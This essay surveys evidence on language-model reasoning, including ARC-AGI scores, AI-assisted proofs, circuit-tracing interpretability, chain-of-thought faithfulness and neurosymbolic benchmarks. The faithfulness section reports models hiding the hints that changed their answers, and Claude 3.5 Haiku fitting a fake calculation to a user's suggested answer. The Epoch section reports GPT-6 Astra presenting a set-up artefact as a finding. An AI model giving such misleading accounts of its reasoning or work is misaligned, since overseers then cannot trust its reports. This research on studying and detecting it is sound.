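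Dellibarda Varela and colleagues replicated the tests later in 2025 in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They had models solve the Tower of Hanoi in stages, which made output length much less of a constraint, but the models still began to fail at around eight disks. On river crossing, models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs once the researchers included only solvable ones. The collapse on river crossing was therefore mostly caused by the test, while the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi was at least partly real.

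This failure was also avoidable. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) used a language model for every move to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave the model the strategy and the current position, asked for a single move, and repeated the question until one answer was far enough ahead of the others. Voting like this can make errors much rarer. If a model is wrong once in a thousand moves and its mistakes are independent, a majority of three answers is wrong only about three times in a million. That would raise the chance of solving the puzzle with ten disks from 36% to 99.7%.

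The model had help from an ordinary program that kept track of the disks and counted the votes, so this is a success for the whole system. But it undermines the claim that Apple's result shows a limit on what language models can do, because the same kind of model that fails in one long attempt can succeed when something limits the effect of each mistake.

### What the catalogue of failures contains

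The review that Marcus cites against reasoning models, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), brings together many separate studies of such failures. It sorts them into those that stem from how language models work, those limited to a particular subject, and those that appear after a small change to a question. The reviewers say they are not trying to settle whether language models reason as people do. They want developers to learn from the failures, so the conclusion that such models are the wrong approach is Marcus's own.

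Current models still struggle with some of the review's examples. Even Claude Fable 5 miscounted long rows of identical items in Dai and Fan's test. Experiments in 2026 also reproduced the reversal curse, but in small open models. Changing the names and numbers in school mathematics problems now lowers the stronger models' scores by only a few points. Many of the review's other examples come from studies of models that companies have since replaced, so its catalogue is more useful as a list of things to test than as a description of AI at the end of 2026.

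### ARC-AGI: from under 1% to 100% in nine months

A test of reasoning should use problems that a model can't have memorised. This is the aim of ARC-AGI, a series of benchmarks that the AI researcher François Chollet began and the ARC Prize Foundation now runs. In the first two versions, the solver studies a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

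The strongest models now do better than most people on the second version, ARC-AGI-2. In September 2026, Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) listed scores of 95% for OpenAI's model and 90% for Anthropic's. People average around 60%, according to Geeky Gadgets' *GPT-5.2 Just Hit 75% on ARC AGI*. Much smaller systems have caught up too. ARC Prize's annual contest tests programs on hidden puzzles and requires them to run offline, without calling a commercial model. The winning score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in December 2026, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, also took the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

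ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces the grids with small video games that have no instructions. The player has to discover what each control does, what the goal is and how to reach it. People with no preparation solved all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1%, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported at the launch. These figures are on different scales. The human one records whether people could finish the games at all. The models' score also depends on how many actions they took, compared with the second-best of ten people who played each game for the first time:

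level score = (human actions / model's actions)²

The score can't exceed 100%, and later levels count for more. If the person needed 10 actions to finish a level, a model that needs 20 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%.

ARC Prize studied 160 attempts by two of the models that failed, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* (2026) describes a game in which Opus knew by its fourth step that one control rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint. It never worked out that it had to line up the container before pouring. GPT-5.5 thought a game about key combinations was Breakout and tried to play it that way. Critics of deep learning would predict these failures, because the models relied on a resemblance to something in their training data and did not combine what they had discovered.

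Newer models overcame them within months. The table shows OpenAI's models. The last column gives their scores when the test carried the model's reasoning over from one action to the next.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard test | Reasoning kept between actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | – |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
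| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 100% |

In September, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The gap between the last two columns led to an argument about what the scores measure. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the 99.9% to the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. The harness matters, since both tests used the same model. In July, the standard test discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. By September, it let GPT-6 Astra carry forward notes it had chosen to write. The alternative test preserved the model's internal reasoning and condensed long conversations.

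It does not follow that the software solved the games. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use, if the company reports them along with the cost. One benchmark-specific harness had raised Claude Opus 4.6's score to 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew, but the model still scored 0% on a game they didn't know. The settings behind the 99.9% contain no knowledge of the games. They let the model remember its own thinking, as human players do. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% was therefore partly due to forgetting, which a reader who saw only that score could easily have mistaken for an inability to reason.

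More reasoning also helped, in contrast to what Apple found on its largest puzzles. Raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from medium to the maximum increased its score on the standard test from 38.6% to 62.7%. The cost of running the test fell from $48,090 to $26,098 because the model finished games in fewer actions.

ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. Both sides of the neurosymbolic dispute can cite this as support. The model succeeded by working with symbols, which the critics say reasoning requires, but it had no built-in symbolic component for these games.

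### Problems that nobody had solved

Mathematics gives the clearest evidence that models can now reason at length and with originality. In July 2025, a month after Apple's study, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without a proof checker. But Olympiad problems have known solutions, and good students solve them in a few hours. In 2026, AI began to settle questions that professional mathematicians had failed to answer for decades. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* counts hundreds settled since September.

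The best known is the Riemann hypothesis. In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function, which starts from the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and extends to complex numbers. It equals zero at the negative even integers. Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2, which would determine how closely the prime numbers follow their expected distribution. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof that he had developed with Claude. As IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains, it also covers the generalised hypothesis for a wider family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

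The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. By the next day, specialists had compiled all 175,187 files and confirmed that the theorem matched the standard statement of the Riemann hypothesis and relied on no unproven assumptions. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that several independently written programs also accepted the proof, and that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

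Alpöge and Claude worked together for about six weeks. He steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances involving some mathematics he had not mastered. So the proof isn't evidence of what a model does unaided. But it would be hard to argue that Claude was only reproducing steps from its training data, because that data contained no such proof.

Without a checker, compounding error would have ruined a proof of this length. Even if each line had a 99.9999% chance of being right, the chance that all 17 million were right would be about 4 in 100 million. Lean rejects a faulty step, and the model can then try again, so mistakes slow the work but don't accumulate.

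On 24 November, OpenAI released two results that settled questions about computation. One concerns the number of steps needed to multiply two matrices, which are tables of numbers, with n rows and n columns each. The school method takes about n³ steps, and decades of research had lowered the exponent to about 2.37. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4* (Maier, 2026) describes the AI-generated proof that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 9/4. When n doubles, the best possible method therefore takes about 4.8 times as many steps, compared with 8 times for the school method. Many researchers had expected the limit to be 2, so the model can't have reached 9/4 by repeating the consensus.

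The other result is a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which Gil Kalai (2026) discusses in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*. The conjecture concerns polyhedra, shapes with flat sides, in any number of dimensions. Warren Hirsch conjectured in 1957 that in d dimensions, a path of at most n − d edges connects any two corners of a shape with n sides. For a cube, the limit is 6 − 3 = 3, which is the number of edges on the shortest path between opposite corners. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but it exceeded the limit only slightly. Mathematicians could still hope that the longest necessary path grows no faster than some fixed power of n and d. The new result rules this out, and Lean has verified the proof.

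A month earlier, OpenAI had announced that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false and that the Kakeya conjecture holds in all dimensions, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI announces three ‘major’ scientific discoveries in math, computer science and physics* reports. The hypothesis was that certain logic problems can't be solved in much less than exponential time, and much of the theory of algorithms had assumed it.

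We can't tell from these successes how often models fail on such problems, because companies announce what worked. Some of the proofs also draw heavily on earlier ideas. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, said that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, used many things people had toyed with but never managed to put together. Putting them together is still reasoning, and much human mathematics works the same way. Keating's first impression of the Riemann proof was that its approach was completely different.

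### Work that no program can mark

The research group Epoch AI tested whether models could do its own staff's jobs. In the October version of the test, researchers gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff marked the results against a list of what they would expect from a colleague. The top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of these requirements on average.

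Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) note in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a manager would have rejected every result or sent it back for revision, so the 65% figure doesn't mean the models completed 65% of the tasks. They add that the models may have met mostly the easier requirements. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment. Asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, with many examples to follow, Fable 5.1 crammed so much into the chart that it was hard to read.

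GPT-6 Astra made a more revealing mistake when it ran a small experiment on other language models. It set their length limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a major finding about the models. Critics had accused Apple's researchers of a similar mistake. Spotting the error requires suspecting that a surprising result might come from the set-up, but it doesn't require deep mathematics.

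Epoch repeated the exercise with six newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

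This is a small test at one organisation, and the staff who set the standard also did the marking. But other observers describe the same unevenness. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that the model solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that the remaining gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer about simple errors or made-up facts.

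### What "limited reasoning" can still mean

If the phrase means that language models can't find a long, original argument, it is false of the strongest systems of late 2026. A critic could still defend the claim by requiring a model to work alone, without a proof checker, but few mathematicians would meet an equivalent standard, since they use paper and rely on colleagues to find their mistakes.

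Task length does not determine where models break down either. In an Anthropic experiment, Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 copies of AI agents for eight days and produced a working operating system from an empty folder, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Yet its predecessor, Fable 5, couldn't reliably count 400 identical letters. Building the operating system took far more steps, but the agents could test each piece of code and repair what didn't work, whereas someone counting identical letters in their head gets no signal when they skip one.

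This evidence better fits a narrower claim, that models reason unreliably when nothing outside them exposes their mistakes, and that they can't yet judge their own work well enough to catch those mistakes themselves. This would explain why settling for a first attempt does so much damage in research but so little in Lean, where the checker rejects bad attempts. Training may widen the difference, because developers can automatically reward a model for a correct proof or a working program, but not for a good choice of research question. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the related possibility that the ability behind the Riemann proof doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding.

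Alternatively, the models may have had less practice at Epoch's kind of work, or lacked background that its employees share. Researchers could test the idea by giving models an independent reviewer on the same tasks and measuring how much their scores rise.

This evidence doesn't show that every neural network must have the weakness, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to 100% in nine months, which is a reason not to assume so. It is also less clear that symbols are the cure, because a symbolic checker is most useful where people can state exactly what counts as correct, and models already do best in those subjects.

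## In what sense are neural networks black boxes?

A proof checker can catch a model's mistake without anyone knowing how the model made it. Where no such checker exists, people may want to inspect the model itself, but critics object that a neural network is a black box. The phrase covers three complaints: people can't interpret the network's weights, they can't get a reliable explanation of its answers from it, and they can't prove how it will behave on new inputs. By late 2026, researchers could trace parts of some calculations inside language models and prove narrow properties of much smaller networks. A hybrid of neural and symbolic parts is easier to inspect, but only in the steps after its neural part has produced symbols.

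### What the complaint covers

Meta has published all eight billion weights of its language model Llama 3.1 8B, but nobody could tell from reading them how the model works out which month comes six months after August. Researchers had to run experiments to find out.

A model's explanation of how it works can be wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, correctly added 36 and 59 and then explained that it had carried the 1, but experiments on its internal activity suggested that it had used a different method.

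Good test results don't establish what a network will do on new inputs, either. A classifier can label every test photograph correctly and still mistake a cat for a dog after an attacker slightly alters the pixels. More tests may turn up more such pictures, but they can't show that none are left.

A system can have one of these problems without the others. Mathematicians can prove something about a network even when nobody understands it, and a simple formula is a black box to outsiders if its owner keeps it secret. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin distinguishes systems too complicated for anyone to understand from systems that are merely proprietary.

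Opacity also makes other weaknesses harder to find. Rudin cites a network for reading x-rays that relied on the word "portable", which appeared in some images to indicate the type of machine. Hospitals tend to use portable machines for patients who are too ill to move, so the word can help predict disease, but a hospital with different equipment would get worse results. A doctor would spot "portable" in a short list of rules, but with a network somebody has to suspect the shortcut and test for it. Contradictions are also harder to find, because people can compare two written rules directly but have to ask a network both questions.

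### The case for simple models

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, such as whether to release someone on bail, developers should build models that people can understand. She opposes the common practice of training a black box and then adding a second model to explain it.

Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. On data from Broward County in Florida, it was about as accurate as these rules:

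- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

An algorithm called CORELS learned the rules from data by minimising

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

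With λ at 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, so if clerks mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73).

Rudin objects that added explanations can predict a model's answers well and still misstate their cause. Suppose a black box uses only age and criminal record, both of which correlate with race in the data. A second model could imitate it accurately with a rule about race, and a judge would then wrongly conclude that the black box had used race. Heat maps mark the important parts of a picture but don't show how the network used them. In one of her examples, the map for "Siberian husky" looks much the same as the map for "transverse flute".

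Rudin also gives a reason to expect that simple, accurate models exist. Many different models usually fit a limited amount of data almost equally well. If this set of models, which she calls the Rashomon set, is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one. The strength of this argument depends on the data, and Rudin's evidence comes mostly from tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of arrests. She had never encountered a high-stakes problem that needed a black box, but she allows that some may exist, and that simple models can take more expertise and computation to build.

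Pictures and text don't come with such columns. For pictures, Rudin describes networks that compare parts of an image with parts of training images, such as a bird's head with a typical sparrow's head, and add up the similarities. These were about as accurate as the networks they were based on, though each network still learns its own measure of similarity. Nobody has an interpretable model that can converse or write software as language models do. Rudin's proposed law would ban a black box only where an equally accurate interpretable model exists, so it would still allow most uses of language models.

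Interpretable systems are sometimes less accurate than black-box ones. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2025), describes a neurosymbolic fact-checking system that was notably less accurate than its black-box rival, and a detector of misleading posts that trailed its rival by a few points. But a rule-based system for extracting relations from documents beat its rival on one benchmark and matched it on others. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of interpretability. For example, the fact-checking system had little training data, and the detector's rival probably had better vision models.

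COMPAS is weak evidence about deep learning, because experts designed it by hand. Rudin thinks COMPAS would be interpretable if its owner published it. An explanation can also leave things out without being false, provided that researchers can test it on the original model. Recent work on the internal workings of language models tries to test explanations in this way.

### How researchers trace a calculation

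The individual units of a language model are hard to interpret because many features share each unit. This is called superposition, and Gorton and Lewis blame it for adversarial examples. To get units that are easier to interpret, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a second network to reproduce the output of some of the model's layers. The second network has far more units than those layers, 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but training penalises it for using many at once, so only about 235 are active for each token. The researchers call these units features and name them by reading the texts that activate them. Many respond to something recognisable, such as Texas or numbers ending in 6.

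For a given prompt, researchers calculate how strongly each active feature raises or lowers the others and the final answer. They then remove the weak links to get a readable diagram, called a circuit. The diagram describes the second network, so they check whether it also holds for the original model by changing the same features there.

In Anthropic's companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), researchers gave Haiku the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The diagram had a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento", so it was using the intermediate step to reach its answer.

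For 36 + 59, Lindsey and colleagues found two parallel paths in Haiku. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other used the memorised fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they gave 95. Haiku's explanation instead described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The researchers suggest that Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process. The same last-digit feature was also active when Haiku predicted the year of a journal's 36th volume, which is 36 plus the year before the journal began, a year ending in 9.

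### How much the circuits cover

Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and even in those they think they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Ameisen and colleagues measured coverage more formally in a small 18-layer model. When they replaced layers of the model with features built to imitate them, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts. They had excluded prompts where the original model was wrong or very confident, so the sample was fairly hard. To study a single prompt closely, they added correction terms, which nobody can interpret, to make the replacement network match the original exactly. They could then trace about 61% of the influence on the answer from the input entirely through features. A more lenient score that also counts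 partly explained steps was 80%.

More recent figures are similar. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports 61.7% and 90.2% for a new design, the best of the four designs it compares. Scores from different models and prompts aren't strictly comparable, though. The unexplained part also matters to the answer. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that removing the correction terms from one kind of circuit severely disrupts the model.

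The method also takes the model's attention as given, so it can show what information moved from one word to another but not why. It can also oversimplify. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", one version showed a chain of seven steps that the main version collapsed into one layer, and Ameisen and colleagues accept that this may hide something the model does. Rudin's warning therefore still applies, because the second network may reach the same answer in a different way. Researchers can guard against this by changing features in the original model, but only for the links they test.

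### Adding months

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, May 2026) used different methods to find an adding mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B. When asked questions such as "what month is six months after August?", the model treated August as 8, added 6 to get 14, and converted 14 to February. The researchers had expected it to count around a circle of twelve months.

Llama represents a number by its position on several circles, each of which records the remainder after division by a different number. It adds on all the circles at once:

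| Circle | 6 | 8 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder after dividing by 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remainder after dividing by 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Remainder after dividing by 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Remainder after dividing by 20 | 6 | 8 | 14 |

Goodfire, the company where many of the researchers work, suggests in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* that Llama needs the small circles because positions on the large ones are imprecise. Haiku similarly combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit.

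Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 units in one layer. Llama uses these units for plain sums, months, weekdays and hours. When they copied the relevant activity from "6+8=" into a question about months, Llama tended to answer "February". They also copied activity from month questions that Llama got wrong into plain sums. This produced the correct sum 63% of the time, so the model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the total into a month.

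Testing Llama's answers alone could not have shown this, and it bears on the critics' case in two ways. Llama reuses one procedure for several subjects, as a programmer would, but the procedure as a whole is not a general rule. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that Llama was always right about months when the sum was 12 or less, but only 36.3% of the time over all sums up to 96. The account of the mechanism is unfinished, because the researchers had to amplify the circles tenfold to control the answer.

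### Does written reasoning give the real cause?

A reasoning model writes out its steps in ordinary language, which seems to make it much easier to see how it reaches an answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets two conditions for this reasoning to be faithful. The written steps must be sufficient to determine the answer, and they must be necessary, meaning that the model does not answer directly from the question and justify the answer afterwards.

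Researchers often test this by adding a hint to the prompt, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 open models, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Among the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the share in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size. The figures depend on the grader, since three grading methods applied to the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. In a keyword search, the reasoning mentioned the hint about 87% of the time and the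 final answers about 29%. Young takes this to mean that models suppress the admission, but a short answer may simply leave out most of the reasoning behind it.

Checking whether a model mentions a hint can show that its account is incomplete, but not that the rest of the account is true. Lindsey and colleagues looked for the cause of Haiku's answers in its internal activity. When Haiku wrote out the square root of 0.64, that activity matched its written steps. Another problem required it to multiply the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate, by 5. A user had suggested that the final answer was 4, so Haiku worked backwards, divided 4 by 5 and presented 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's suggestion, Haiku's supposed calculation changed to fit.

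*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model can't do the task without it, and that a model may otherwise keep writing long after it has settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into the written steps to see whether they affect what follows, and it also links the faithfulness of the reasoning to the difficulty of the task. Even incomplete reasoning can help people supervise a model, and other researchers study how far it can be relied on for supervision.

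### Proofs about networks

Formal verification takes up the third complaint, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the network. A network follows a precise sequence of arithmetic steps, so in principle people can prove things about it, as *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out. A typical property is

for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i, the network labels x′ "cat"

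where x is a particular picture of a cat and ε is the largest change to any of its numbers. In the linear classifier used earlier to explain adversarial examples, the cat scored 0.5 and changes of 8/255 could lower the score by 0.96. Halving the limit to 4/255 halves the greatest possible drop to 0.48. The score then stays above zero, which proves that no attack of that size can succeed, including attacks that nobody has tried.

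Deep networks are harder to verify. A verifier calculates upper and lower limits for each unit, layer by layer, but the limits grow too wide because it combines worst cases that can't occur together. It then splits the problem into cases according to whether particular units are active. If 30 units remain undecided, there may be 2³⁰ cases, or more than a billion.

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the problems used to test 13 verification tools in July. The table gives the sizes of some of the networks.

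| Network | Weights and other parameters | Numbers in the input |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision detection | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers for tiny pictures | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Image classifier for 64-pixel-class pictures (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| VGGNet16, an older image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 |

A network's inclusion in the competition shows only that tools tried to verify it. The vision transformers were small because their designers cut the number of layers to make verification feasible. The transformers labelled only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and the attack limit was 1/255, an eighth of the usual one. Rounding also complicates verification, because many tools analyse networks as if the arithmetic were exact, while a computer running the network rounds its numbers.

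Llama 3.1 8B is 58 times the size of the largest network in the table, and the number of possible inputs is another obstacle. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a verifier which can only query the model would, in the worst case, have to try them all. Proofs become practical only for sets of inputs whose structure a formula can describe. A proof also requires a formula for the property being proved, and nobody has one for "gives sound medical advice".

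### Are hybrids transparent?

Marra and colleagues accept that a logical trace doesn't explain how the network produced its symbols. They add that a hybrid is interpretable only if its symbols mean what people think they mean and its symbolic reasoning is not too complex. Even readable rules can be too numerous to follow. Rudin notes that some rule-learning algorithms may use 200 conditions where 5 would be just as accurate.

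How much of a neurosymbolic system people can inspect also depends on how developers combine the neural and symbolic parts. If they use logic only during training, as Calanzone and colleagues did when they penalised models for breaking rules about albatrosses and daffodils, the finished system is an ordinary network with no rules to inspect. Marra and colleagues therefore see an advantage in keeping the symbolic part explicit when the system runs.

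A concept bottleneck model is one of the simplest designs that does this. It has two stages:

picture → concepts → answer

One network might estimate whether a bird has a striped wing, a yellow throat and a short beak, and a second stage would name the species from those estimates alone. A user who disagrees with the answer can see that the network reported a yellow throat, correct it to white and get a new answer. But the user can't see why the network reported yellow. It might have relied on the light or the background, much as the x-ray network relied on "portable".

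The design also needs a suitable list of concepts, and usually training pictures labelled for each concept. If the list omits the feature that separates two species, the second stage can't use that feature. Newer versions get the concepts and labels from pre-trained vision-language models, which saves work but may carry over those models' errors.

Guarantees from checking a system's actions also depend on the network. A symbolic layer can stop a car for a pedestrian at a crossing only if the network has detected the pedestrian. To remove that condition, someone would have to prove that the network recognises pedestrians in every street scene, which requires a formal definition of "pedestrian" and a verifier that can handle a network as large as the car's.

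## Do neurosymbolic systems do better on the same tests?

Neurosymbolic systems beat purely neural ones on some tests, mostly those where people already know an exact rule, such as adding digits or solving the Tower of Hanoi. On tests without a known exact rule, they have usually tied or lost. Even the wins are hard to interpret, because the neurosymbolic system is often given information that the neural one has to learn. Neurosymbolic systems can also fail in a distinctive way, by reaching correct answers using symbols that have the wrong meanings.

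### Adding two handwritten digits

Researchers often explain hybrids with a small task called MNIST-Add. The input is two pictures of handwritten digits and the answer is their sum. The training examples give only the sum, so a pair of pictures might be labeled 9 with nothing to show which digits they contain.

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, describe how DeepProbLog, a programming language for hybrids, handles the task. A neural network processes each picture separately and outputs a probability for each of the ten digits. A logic program contains the rule that the total is the first digit plus the second. The probability of a total y is then

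P(total = y) = Σ P(first = a) · P(second = b)

where the sum runs over every pair of digits a and b that add up to y. Suppose the network gives the first picture a probability of 0.8 of being a 3 and 0.2 of being a 5, and the second picture 0.7 of being a 6 and 0.3 of being a 4.

| First digit | Second digit | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 |
| 5 | 4 | 9 | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 |
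| 3 | 4 | 7 | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 |
| 5 | 6 | 11 | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 |

Two pairs add up to 9, so the probability of 9 is 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62. If the label is 9, training adjusts the network's weights to raise that probability. The pair 3 and 6 accounts for 90% of it, so training mostly makes the network more confident that the pictures show a 3 and a 6. The network can learn to read digits this way even though no training example labels the individual digits.

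A purely neural system replaces the program with more layers. It must learn both to read and to add from the same labels, and it treats each total as a separate category, like "cat" or "dog".

### Where the hybrid gained and where it didn't

*On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (Richards, Yaros and colleagues, 2025) compared hybrid and neural systems on six tasks. The hybrids used programs written in Scallop, a language similar to DeepProbLog that saves time by counting only the k most likely combinations. The neural systems used the same kind of network to process the pictures or sounds, but had learned layers in place of the program.

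Each cell gives percentages for the neural system first and the hybrid (k = 3) second. The attack and distortion columns show how much of its ordinary accuracy a system lost, so a fall from 80% to 40% counts as 50%. Calibration error is the average gap between a system's confidence and its accuracy. The attacks varied in strength between tasks, so only comparisons within a row are fair.

| Task | Accuracy | Lost under attack | Lost to distortion | Calibration error |
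|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 98.4 / 98.6 | 8.0 / 4.5 | 37.8 / 20.0 | 1.2 / 1.2 |
| Sum of five digits | 28.3 / 96.3 | 99.1 / 10.4 | 58.4 / 47.9 | 34.5 / 3.0 |
| How many of five digits are 3 or 4 | 97.5 / 98.1 | 31.4 / 9.0 | 27.8 / 14.5 | 2.1 / 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10 pictures | 77.2 / 71.3 | 97.2 / 94.3 | 19.6 / 18.7 | 12.7 / 16.4 |
| Leaf identification | 86.3 / 81.8 | 60.0 / 70.5 | 30.2 / 29.7 | 6.6 / 7.5 |
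| Pathfinder (are two dots connected?) | 72.6 / 73.4 | 71.3 / 99.0 | – | 3.6 / 3.8 |
| Spoken words | 86.2 / 84.8 | 66.4 / 86.9 | – | 4.7 / 8.4 |

The hybrid's largest advantage, on sums of five digits, mainly shows the value of being able to add from the start. The neural system had to learn addition from the totals, some of which hardly ever occur. For example, only one in 100,000 combinations of five digits adds up to 0.

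The counting task is a fairer test of robustness because both systems were almost equally accurate on ordinary pictures. Under attack, the hybrid lost 9.0% of its accuracy and the neural system lost 31.4%. This is probably because an attacker can exploit errors in the neural system's learned counting layers as well as in digit reading, whereas no change to a picture can make the hybrid's program count wrongly.

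On the other four tasks, adding symbols helped little or not at all. For CIFAR-10, the hybrid's network predicted 11 concepts, such as whether the object has wheels, and a table of facts mapped these to one of the ten categories. This was about 6 points less accurate than predicting the category directly, and both systems fell below 5% accuracy under attack. Larger values of k helped a little on other tasks. With k = 15, the hybrid got 87.7% of the spoken words right, slightly more than the neural system, but it was still more vulnerable to attack. The hybrid's confidence was also usually less well calibrated in the worst case, even on some tasks where it was more accurate.

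Supporters of hybrids hope that they will need less training data, but in these tests the hybrid's advantage depended on the task. With 5% of the training data, the hybrid got 91.7% of three-digit sums right and the neural system got 17.8%. On counting 3s and 4s, where the rule is easy to learn, the hybrid led by only 95.0% to 93.0%. On CIFAR-10, the neural system led by 41.1% to 30.1%.

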